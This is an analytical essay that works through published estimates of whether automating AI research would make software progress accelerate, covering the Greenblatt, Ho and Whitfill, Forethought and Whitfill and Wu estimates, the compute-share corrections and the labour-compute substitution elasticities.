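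Greenblatt's first attempt divided the yearly growth factors themselves, which gave 3.5 / (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6) = 1.52. The forum user deep, in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, re-analysed the numbers and pointed out that a ratio of growth factors depends on the period chosen. The same trends would give 2.3 over two years and 1.04 over one month. A ratio of logarithmic rates is the same over any period, so deep used the formula from the previous estimate, and Greenblatt accepted the correction.

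With Greenblatt's inputs, effort grows at:

0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.84

The three values for software growth then give:

- 3 times a year: 1.10 / 0.84 = 1.3
- 3.5 times a year: 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5
- 4 times a year: 1.39 / 0.84 = 1.7

The middle value is almost the same as the 1.52 from the faulty method, but only by coincidence. The reply also contains a small error, giving the denominator as 0.79. deep originally reported an r of 1.6 and correctly changed it to 1.5 when Greenblatt questioned the arithmetic, but could not work out where 1.6 had come from. Dividing 1.25 by 0.79 gives 1.6.

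Greenblatt at first assumed that doubling software efficiency slightly more than doubles the labour AI can supply. After a comment by Davidson, Greenblatt leaned towards a fourfold increase, reasoning that the same training compute then produces a more capable model. That would double r, to about 3 for the middle case. The fourfold figure is a guess about how much research a more capable model does, and the growth rates provide no evidence on it.

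### Why the results differ

Greenblatt gets a higher figure mostly by treating labour differently. In the table, software growth stays fixed at a factor of 3 per year while the inputs change one step at a time.

| Inputs | Log growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt's compute and unadjusted staff (3 times a year) | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| After lowering labour growth to 2 times for falling quality | 0.97 | 1.13 |
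| After the penalty for parallel work (1.6 times) | 0.84 | 1.31 |

The two sets of lab inputs agree quite well before the adjustments. The quality adjustment is enough to move r across the threshold, and it looks too large. If staff triple each year while quality-adjusted labour only doubles, average quality falls by a third each year, and after three years the average researcher contributes about 30% as much as at the start. A decline that steep is hard to believe over several years, even though labs may well be hiring less experienced people.

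In the Jones law, the exponent λ already covers duplicated effort, and r is λ/β. Applying the parallel-work penalty to the growth of labour before dividing moves the penalty from λ into the measure of effort, so the quotient is closer to 1/β. This is legitimate if better software makes each AI researcher faster or more capable, which is how Greenblatt thinks of it. If better software just lets a lab run more copies side by side, the penalty has to apply to those copies too, because they also duplicate one another's work. Dividing by the unadjusted growth of labour, as the definition of r requires, gives 1.1 to 1.4 for Greenblatt's range of software growth.

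The compute share matters more here than it did for OpenAI, because after Greenblatt's adjustments compute grows about three times as fast as labour in logarithmic terms. Using a share of 0.67 instead of 0.4 raises the growth of effort from 0.84 to 1.08 and lowers r to between 1.0 and 1.3. Using 0.4 instead of 0.67 would raise Ho and Whitfill's result from 0.96 to 1.07. Neither share comes from a direct measurement of how research output responds to compute.

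Paper counts give a higher r than OpenAI's inputs because papers multiplied more slowly than the lab's budget and staff. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of input in a young field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. OpenAI's inputs are a very narrow measure, since they cover one company that had just released a hit product, while the paper count includes universities worldwide. Paper counts can also go back to 2012, when the efficiency data begin, whereas lab figures from after ChatGPT's release cover only the boom.

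Paper counts omit experiment compute, so if compute grew faster than the literature, the r based on papers is too high. The OpenAI index omits academic research, which probably makes its r too low. These two omissions alone would put the true value between the estimates, but the index also uses compute spending, which pushes its r up.

### Software progress at ten times a year

All of these calculations use software growth of 3 or 4 times a year. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10 times. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs unchanged, that gives:

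r = ln 10 / 1.15 = 2.30 / 1.15 = 2.0

With Greenblatt's inputs, the result would be about 2.8. The essay predicts that raising the growth factor from 3 to 10 should increase estimates of r several-fold, but r depends on the logarithm of that factor, so it only about doubles. The OpenAI estimate still rises from just under one (0.96) to well above it (2.0), almost entirely because of a changed judgement about how fast software improves. Anson Ho published the essay in February 2026, just over three months after the post with Whitfill, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

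The new calculation divides a best guess about software progress in early 2026 by input growth from late 2022 to 2025. The Epoch AI essay says in a note that its author is unsure how fast software improved before post-training became so important, and that progress may have sped up. If it did, the tenfold growth applies only to recent years and should be divided by input growth from those same years.

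Consistent dates require a growth rate for software and a growth rate for effort over the same period, from the same group of developers. Ideally the effort series would start a little earlier, since labs do the research some months before they release the model. For 2012 to 2023 there is an efficiency trend but no lab series to set against it. OpenAI did not exist for the first few of those years. More recent periods allow rough matches:

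| Software growth | Research effort | Division | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times a year (Scher's median, models from 2023 to 2025) | OpenAI, late 2022 to 2025 | 2.77 / 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 10 times a year (best guess, early 2026) | OpenAI, newer figures | 2.30 / 0.91 | 2.5 |
| 10 times a year (best guess, early 2026) | Anthropic, newer figures | 2.30 / 1.29 | 1.8 |
| 10 times a year (best guess, early 2026) | Anthropic, if AI tools doubled labour within a year | 2.30 / 1.52 | 1.5 |

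The dates match best in the first row, but Scher's method can count catching up with the frontier as progress at the frontier, which makes r too high. The other rows combine a guess about the whole industry with one company's inputs. All four results are above one, which is some evidence that r is above one, but each relies on a high estimate of software growth. If software growth were 3 times a year, all four would be between 0.7 and 1.2.

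If software progress really has accelerated, the steady-growth formula no longer holds exactly, and the extra term found for chess has the opposite sign. Suppose the log growth rate rose from 1.10 to 2.30 over three years, effort grew steadily at 1.15, and β is 1. The correction then adds about 0.2, raising r at the end of the period from the steady-growth estimate of 2.0 to 2.2. This assumes that the measure of effort is complete. If software sped up because AI tools were doing research that headcount doesn't capture, effort also grew faster than 1.15, and 2.0 is too high.

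The Epoch AI essay also objects that dividing all of the measured efficiency gains by research effort gives researchers too much credit, to the extent that larger training runs produced those gains. This objection applies to every estimate here. If a quarter of the tenfold trend, in logarithms, came from larger runs, the numerator would fall from 2.30 to 1.73 and r would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. Nobody has measured the true fraction for recent models.

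## Forethought's 2025 estimates and their adjustments

Forethought published two estimates of r in 2025, both starting from image recognition instead of language models. The March report, by Eth and Davidson, put r at about 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the constant-hardware value at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both estimates combine a few measurements with several judgements that are large enough to move r above or below one.

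### An anchor from image recognition

In the March report, Eth and Davidson use language models to estimate the pace of progress, a doubling of efficiency about every 6 months. They guess that automation might initially shorten the doubling time to a month or two. For r, they start from Epoch AI's computer vision estimate of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, rather than dividing the language-model trend by the growth of language-model research.

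The training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. An r of 1.4 implies that the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 9 × 1.4 = 12.6 months.

This count leaves out experiment compute, as do the counts of papers used for language models. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort fits the efficiency data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

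Forethought chose computer vision because it considered the other fields Epoch AI had analysed less relevant to frontier AI. Epoch AI's central estimates for those fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for logical satisfiability solvers. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate, which has a standard error of 0.15. None of its estimates is statistically distinguishable from one, and Epoch AI does not regard them as strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway growth.

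For language models, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as in vision. Ho and Whitfill's later estimate from paper counts agrees with this, but their estimate of r from OpenAI's staff and compute is 0.96.

The March report also includes a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure. Close to half of the families barely improved, so the median family is just outside that group, and a slightly different sample could have given a much lower r.

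Eth and Davidson then raise the vision estimate for two reasons. Post-training methods and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might as much as double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures only partly capture, might plausibly double it again. Applied in full, these adjustments would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Their best guess, based on judgement, is that r lies between 1 and 4. They note that such values would not be unusual for computing, since Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though both may be too high.

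Holding hardware constant halves the range for r, to 0.5–2, because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year or be able to look for easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. Eth and Davidson expect r to be near the bottom of the range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. The halving is also a judgement. It moves the middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, from 2 to 1.

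### The chain from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden replace these broad ranges with a series of explicit adjustments. They also define r slightly differently. In their model, research effort combines cognitive labour, with weight α (alpha), and experiment compute, with weight 1 − α. Their parameter is:

r = λα/β

The fixed-compute feedback parameter includes only the returns to labour, because compute no longer grows. Progress accelerates if the parameter is above one. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give (0.5 × 0.6)/0.25 = 1.2. They estimate r directly and derive β from it, so these values do not independently support the result. They say they know of no good evidence for λ.

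The chain has five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Factor | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, computer vision | none | 1.4 | Estimate from one growth rate |
| Greater capability | 2 | 2.8 | Indirect evidence, weighted by judgement |
| Post-training | 1.45 | 4 | Guess |
| Less growth in experiment compute | 0.75 | 3 | Guess |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured trends |
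| Returns that worsen by 2030 | about 0.7 | 1.2 | Assumed rule and a guessed limit |

**Capability.** Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They give the experiments more weight and choose 2. Half a doubling comes from their assumption that the same improvement reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of √2. The other 1.5 doublings come from the greater output of a more capable model.

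Some evidence supports this factor, but none of it concerns AI systems doing frontier research. We can check the factor by working out what it implies for a tenfold gain in training efficiency. That gain is 3.3 doublings, which the factor converts into 6.6 doublings of labour. In the model, each doubling of labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.3, so research becomes about 4 times as fast.

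Davidson later compared this with a figure based on a survey that asked AI researchers how much faster a lab would progress if experts replaced its typical staff. Combined with Greenblatt's estimate of how much training compute separates better experts from worse ones, the survey implied a speed-up of only about 2.2 times. Davidson thought the paper might have given capability too much weight, but also that 2.2 might be too low, because Greenblatt assumed some of the compute would go towards faster thinking and more copies. Under the paper's other assumptions, a speed-up of 2.2 would give a capability factor of about 1.1 instead of 2, and a final r of about 0.7.

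Another reader objected to converting capability into numbers of researchers at all, since a superhuman researcher might make discoveries that no number of ordinary ones could. Davidson replied that the conversion uses small differences in ability, where a comparison with extra researchers makes sense, and assumes that each further step in ability helps as much as the last. Nobody has data on whether that assumption holds beyond the human range.

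The vision estimate covers only improvements in basic training, so Davidson and Houlden add an allowance for post-training improvements, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting and the techniques behind OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. These methods could help a lot by letting AI systems think faster, but their benefits may shrink over time if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a compromise between these possibilities, and it adjusts only the output side of the calculation. If the number of people working on post-training has grown faster than the number working on basic training, total effort has grown faster too, and the increase in r should be smaller.

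Davidson and Houlden apply the same two adjustments to the pace of language-model progress. They start from Epoch AI's doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency, shorten it to 6 months to account for post-training, and then to 3 months to account for capability. Their simulations use the 3-month figure, so they assume progress almost three times as fast as the measured trend, based on judgement.

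Growing compute lets researchers run more experiments of a given size each year, but that number would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for this because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for leading models. Those runs have grown along with the compute supply, so labs have not been able to run more experiments of that size. Post-training research also depends less on large experiments.

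This small reduction, of a quarter, is hard to reconcile with the equal weights Forethought gives to labour and compute. With those weights, it is correct only if the logarithm of useful experiment compute grew about a third as fast as the logarithm of the number of researchers. OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than its staff, so the adjustment depends on Forethought's argument that most of the additional compute went into larger experiments, not more of them.

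Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to adjust for growing hardware scale. A new scale of hardware lets researchers find algorithms that work only at that scale, and the first of these may be easy to find. To estimate how much this has helped, Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing scale.

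This is the only adjustment that comes directly from measured trends, but the studies differ in more than scale. For example, OpenAI's data end in 2019, while Epoch AI's continue to 2022. Davidson and Houlden also note that a fixed level of performance needs less and less hardware over time, so progress on a fixed stock of hardware might be slightly faster than OpenAI's trend, which would make their cut too large. But for language models the cut could be too small, since Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations whose benefits grow with scale made up 88% of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. Davidson and Houlden also apply the ratio to the allowance for post-training, although the ratio comes from studies of basic training.

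Together, the adjustments for experiment compute and hardware scale multiply r by 0.42, a slightly larger cut than the halving in the March report.

**Worsening returns.** Most technologies have lower returns to research than software does, and Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like them as it matures. They assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls from 1.7 to zero in equal steps along the way, or by 0.17 per tenfold improvement. They expect one such improvement about every two years and three by 2030, which lowers r by 0.51.

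The size of this reduction depends on when AI takes over AI research. If that happened three years earlier, software would have made about half as much progress by then, and r would be about 1.4. The assumed limit matters less. Elsewhere, the paper's central estimate of this limit is 11 factors of ten after automation, or 14 counted from an earlier starting point. Using 14 would lower r by 0.36 instead of 0.51, for a final value of about 1.3.

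### The range, and what happens without each adjustment

Davidson and Houlden set the ends of their range at a third of 1.2 and three times 1.2, which gives 0.4 to 3.6. The factor of three is a judgement. Within the range they use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 1.8 and 3.6. The probability that r is above one is:

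ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 1.28 / 2.20 = 0.58

This is why they say progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 81% of the probability above one, because it gives more weight to high values. The log-uniform distribution also gives no probability to values below 0.4, including the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy.

The paper's best-known result is also about 60%, but it measures something different. In 57% of the simulations, software alone brings at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year of automation, and in 18% it brings at least ten years' worth. These results also depend on how much automation initially speeds up research (2 to 32 times, with a central value of 8) and on how far software is from its limits. A large initial speed-up can bring three years' worth of progress in one year even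 if r is below one.

At the central value, progress accelerates slightly, with each doubling of software taking about 3% less time than the one before. But r continues to fall as software improves, and it drops below one about a sixth of the way to the limits, measured in doublings. With the limits 11 factors of ten away, software improves somewhat less than a hundredfold before progress begins to slow.

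The next table gives the final r with each adjustment removed in turn. It treats the last adjustment as a 30% cut, because r loses a tenth of its starting value with each of three tenfold improvements. The probabilities again assume a log-uniform distribution, ranging from a third of the new central value to three times that value.

| Adjustment removed | Final r | Probability that r is above one |
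|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Greater capability | 0.6 | 27% |
| Post-training | 0.8 | 41% |
| Less growth in experiment compute | 1.6 | 71% |
| Returns that worsen by 2030 | 1.7 | 74% |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 2.1 | 84% |

Removing either upward adjustment takes r below one. The capability factor matters most, and it is also the hardest to measure.

Davidson and Houlden ran one simulation without the adjustment for worsening returns. The simulation started before full automation, so they did not need to reduce r in advance and used a central value of 1.7. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%. Part of this increase came from starting further from the limits.

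The adjustments largely cancel out. The two upward ones multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward ones divide it by about 3.4, so the final value is about 86% of the starting one. Even if every factor were exactly right, applying them to Epoch AI's whole interval for vision would give a range of about 0.7 to 2.1.

The starting value therefore matters too. Davidson and Houlden mention Epoch AI's higher preliminary figure for language models but don't adjust for it, calling the change speculative and probably minor. The lab data suggest a lower starting value. An 8-month doubling time is a log growth rate of 1.04 a year, and OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year. The ratio is 1.2 rather than 1.4, and the same adjustments bring it to 1.05. Staff numbers alone are the right comparison here because the chain of adjustments deals with compute separately. Starting from the chess estimate of 0.83 would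 give about 0.7, though the hardware-scale ratio comes from image recognition and may not apply to chess.

### Running efficiency on its own

Because the capability factor is so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden include an appendix that leaves it out. There they count only improvements that let a lab run more copies of the same AI system, so they do not need to convert better research into a number of researchers.

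Davidson and Houlden begin with the same vision estimate of 1.4, which measures training efficiency. Training efficiency can double up to twice as often as running efficiency, so the correct r for running efficiency is between 0.7 and 1.4. They choose about 1.

Forethought then raises its estimate of r to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce running costs after training, including distillation, quantization, removing unneeded parameters, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and storing results for reuse. It does not calculate the size of this increase. It concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability.

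However, the appendix leaves out all three downward adjustments in the main chain. Its range of 1 to 2 applies when compute keeps growing and returns have not yet worsened. Together, the adjustments multiply r by about 0.3, which would reduce the range to 0.3 to 0.6. Some of them might be smaller for running efficiency, because techniques such as quantization may need fewer large experiments. But the appendix does not show that efficiency gains alone would be enough for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. By Davidson and Houlden's reasoning, acceleration depends on more capable models doing much better research.

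Epoch AI's estimates for chess, linear programming and satisfiability solvers measure running efficiency directly, so they need no conversion from training efficiency. They range from 0.8 to 3.5, which Davidson and Houlden call broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2. None of these programs is a neural network that can do research, so the estimates provide little evidence of where in that range AI would fall.

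### Precise numbers from uncertain inputs

In the forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader called the model "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The reader worried that equations, probability distributions and thousands of words of estimation would make the forecast look better supported than it was. Much of the estimate of the initial speed-up, for instance, came from five lab employees' guesses.

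The reader's main example was the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden allow a gain of 3 to 30 times for fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning, and the reader asked why it could not be 300 times or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this range was especially poorly grounded. It came from interviewing people about possible improvements and their likely sizes, then having others review the results. Davidson also conceded that the paper had probably underestimated the uncertainty about the limits.

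Davidson disagreed that the model was too complicated, saying that its core is four lines of code and that most of the paper estimates the inputs from several angles. Unlike an intuitive guess, Davidson argued, written equations let readers see what follows from each assumption and try their own numbers. Davidson also argued that the paper had at least as much evidence as earlier work on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Another participant replied that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, and that an openly intuitive guess can be better than an elaborate process built on poor data.

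In response to the exchange, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of how big an explosion would be and added a warning that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. An earlier draft had contained more caveats, but reviewers had considered them excessive.

Most of this criticism concerns the limits, which mainly determine how far an acceleration could go and affect the starting value of r only through the adjustment for worsening returns. The same objection applies to the rest of the chain, though, since the factors for post-training and experiment compute are guesses and the capability factor relies on distant comparisons. Listing the factors separately lets readers see this and test each one, which the March report's single range did not allow, but it does not make the result more accurate. Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence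 Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

Greater uncertainty about the limits would make extreme outcomes more likely. When Davidson raised the upper bound on possible gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed. Greater uncertainty about r itself would bring the probability of acceleration (r above one) closer to 50%. That probability would fall from 58% to 54% if the log-uniform range extended a factor of ten, rather than three, on either side of 1.2.

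## Correcting for a fixed supply of compute

Past data come from labs that were adding both researchers and chips, but after automation on fixed hardware, only the number of researchers grows. Estimates based on those data therefore need a correction. Forethought guessed that a cut of one quarter would account for experiment compute. Economists can instead derive a correction from the compute share, and it is usually much larger. At OpenAI, growth in compute accounted for about three quarters of the growth in research effort between late 2022 and 2025.

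### The Cobb-Douglas correction

The index of research effort used for OpenAI, E = K^s · L^(1−s), is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. K is experiment compute, L is labour and s is the compute share. Putting it into the Jones law gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · K^(sλ) · L^((1−s)λ)

After automation, L = c · A as before, while K no longer changes. Collecting the terms in A gives:

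growth rate of A = constant · A^((1−s)λ − β)

Progress speeds up only if (1 − s)λ is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

fixed-compute feedback parameter = (1 − s) · λ/β = (1 − s) · r > 1

The AI researchers and the experiments must share the same chips. With this function, a lab does best by giving each a constant fraction of the chips, so sharing lowers the pace of research but doesn't change the condition.

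Ho and Whitfill use a compute share of about two thirds, so they divide every estimate of r by three. The value from OpenAI's inputs falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Their estimates from paper counts fall below one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the central values of those estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields, which become 0.4 to 0.63 after the correction. Chan and colleagues calculate that the uncorrected values would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

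A result of 0.32 can be understood as a shortage of labour. If compute had not grown, OpenAI's labour would have had to grow about 33-fold a year to produce the same growth in research effort. Software that improves threefold a year increases AI labour only threefold, which is about a third of the required growth on a log scale. With λ at 1, each doubling of software would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before.

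If software improves tenfold a year, r is 2.0 and the corrected value is about 0.67. Progress would still slow gradually, with each doubling taking about 12% longer than the last. For the corrected value to reach 1 with OpenAI's inputs, software would have to improve about 33-fold a year. That is within the Epoch AI essay's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, but well above its best guess.

The compute share barely affected r itself, but it has a large effect on the corrected value:

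| Compute share | r, software 3 times a year | Corrected | r, software 10 times a year | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.07 | 0.64 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.59 (OpenAI's 2024 budget) | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill's central value) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 (their more careful calculation) | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 0.48 |

At tenfold growth, the corrected value is above one if the compute share is below about 0.53. At threefold growth, it is well below one for every share in the table.

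Greenblatt's own inputs gave an r of 1.3 to 1.7. With a compute share of 0.4, the correction multiplies this by 0.6, giving about 0.8 to 1.0. The forum user deep made the same correction and got 0.9 for the middle case. Greenblatt later guessed that doubling software efficiency quadruples the labour AI can supply, which would double the corrected values to between 1.6 and 2.0 and raise the tenfold estimate for OpenAI from 0.67 to 1.3. The correction for compute therefore lowers r, while the allowance for more capable models raises it. The two adjustments are of similar size, and neither has been measured directly.

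### How readily labour can replace compute

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, 1% more labour always adds the same percentage to research effort, however much labour a lab already has. A lab with a fixed number of chips could therefore reach any pace of research by adding enough researchers. The constant percentage is convenient, but it may not hold for real labs, because researchers might run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments.

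Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab minimising the cost of the same research will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes and the lab switches heavily to the cheaper one. If σ is below one, they are complements and the lab changes its mix only a little. At zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

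The standard function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is:

E = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is one, ρ (rho) is zero and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · K.

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ, giving compute and labour equal weight. The table adds the pace of research if labour grew a thousandfold. This roughly matches the estimate by Chan and colleagues that one developer, which employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its chips.

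| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 32 times | none |

These figures apply to software at its present level. As software improves, ideas become harder to find, and a lab at its ceiling cannot compensate, so each further doubling of efficiency divides the pace of progress by 2^β. A high r does not prevent this slowdown, because r describes what happens when all of research effort grows, and here research effort has stopped growing.

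Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for runaway growth on fixed hardware. In the notation used here, they are:

- If σ is above one, r must be above one, with no correction for compute.
- If σ is exactly one, (1 − s) · r must be above one.
- If σ is below one, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

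If β were negative, a constant team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The same estimate of r can imply acceleration, slowdown or a hard cap, depending on σ.

The conditions describe long-run growth. At the start, an extra 1% of labour adds (1 − s)% to effort whatever the value of σ, so the Cobb-Douglas correction is right for small changes from today's mix of inputs. As labour grows, the effect of an extra 1% rises towards 1% if the inputs are substitutes and falls towards zero if they are complements. For example, the correction reduces r from 2.0 to 0.67 in the case of tenfold software growth, but if σ is 2.58, the corrected value passes one once labour has roughly tripled. Automation could increase labour by much more than that almost immediately.

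### Evidence from four AI labs

Estimates of σ from other industries suggest that labour and capital are complements. In an earlier argument that Davidson answers, Epoch AI used a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 6 times the present pace. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI labs.

They collected yearly data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which made 27 observations. If each lab chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, then:

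ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of a regression of the first logarithm on the second therefore estimates σ. The regression allowed each lab its own constant, to account for lasting differences in productivity. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, but rose to 0.66 in a simulation that also allowed for uncertainty in the data.

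The result arises because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their spending. With a σ of 2.58, halving the relative price of compute leads a lab to use six times as much of it per researcher, which triples its spending on compute relative to its wage bill. If compute and researchers had been complements, spending on compute would have fallen relative to the wage bill.

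However, labs may have bought more compute because their experiments had to get bigger. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

number of experiments = x · (research compute / training compute)

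Here, training compute means the compute the lab uses to train its frontier models. The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000.

This change reverses the result because it changes which input became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier costs five times as much. Labs devoted a growing share of spending to experiments even as each one became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, as buyers do when they can't easily replace the more expensive input. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable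 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates differ from 1 by about two standard errors or more, even using the larger standard errors, so sampling error alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They disagree because they define the input differently. If the simpler version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope. It changed the slope drastically, which favours the frontier version, although the simpler version has better data. Whitfill and Wu would choose the frontier version if they had to, but they note that two faulty models could also disagree in this way.

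The research compute data are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one report of the ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. This affects the frontier version most, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, since research compute is a third of it. Once training compute is held constant, only the number of staff can vary on the left-hand side. The estimate of −0.10 therefore mostly reflects that staff numbers did not move with relative prices, and labs have many other reasons to hire. A real test would need data on each lab's research compute in each year.

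Both versions also include staff who do no research in their headcounts, take many of their wages from job postings and salary websites, and cover only four labs, which is too few for the usual standard errors to be reliable. The model treats all labour as alike, so it can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would need less compute than a larger number of researchers.

Later work has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude from Whitfill and Wu's data that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list several inputs whose scarcity could weaken the loop over time, among them compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.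 The latter matters if better models need many more chips to do useful work. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves it out of the model.

### Getting more research from the same chips

Davidson accepts compute bottlenecks as one of the best objections to a software intelligence explosion, but argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One reason is that estimates from other industries may not apply. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure how output responds within a year or so, before firms reorganise production around the abundant input. Over longer periods, labour and capital look closer to Cobb-Douglas, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks.

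Davidson also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. If ρ were −0.4, an unlimited number of the best possible researchers could speed up today's progress only sixfold. Davidson considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and any below 30-fold somewhat implausible. These judgements are informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

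A more specific reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research labor and experiments then both grow on fixed hardware. *Modeling a Constant Compute Automated AI R&D Process* (2026), a LessWrong post, similarly argues that the CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, so a low σ does not by itself rule out acceleration if new ideas keep making the same chips more productive.

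In the Jones law, cheaper experiments turn K into A · K. If labour is also proportional to A, research effort as a whole rises in proportion to A, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ/β > 1 whatever the value of σ. This would remove the hard cap. It doesn't rescue the estimates that the Cobb-Douglas correction put below one, though, because experiments were getting cheaper in the past too. Past research effort therefore grew faster than the index of staff and compute showed. For OpenAI, the growth rate of effort rises from 1.15 to 1.15 + 0.67 × 1.1 = 1.88, and λ/β falls from 0.96 to 0.58. With tenfold software growth it falls from 2.0 to 0.86. In general:

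λ/β = g_A / (g_E + s · g_A)

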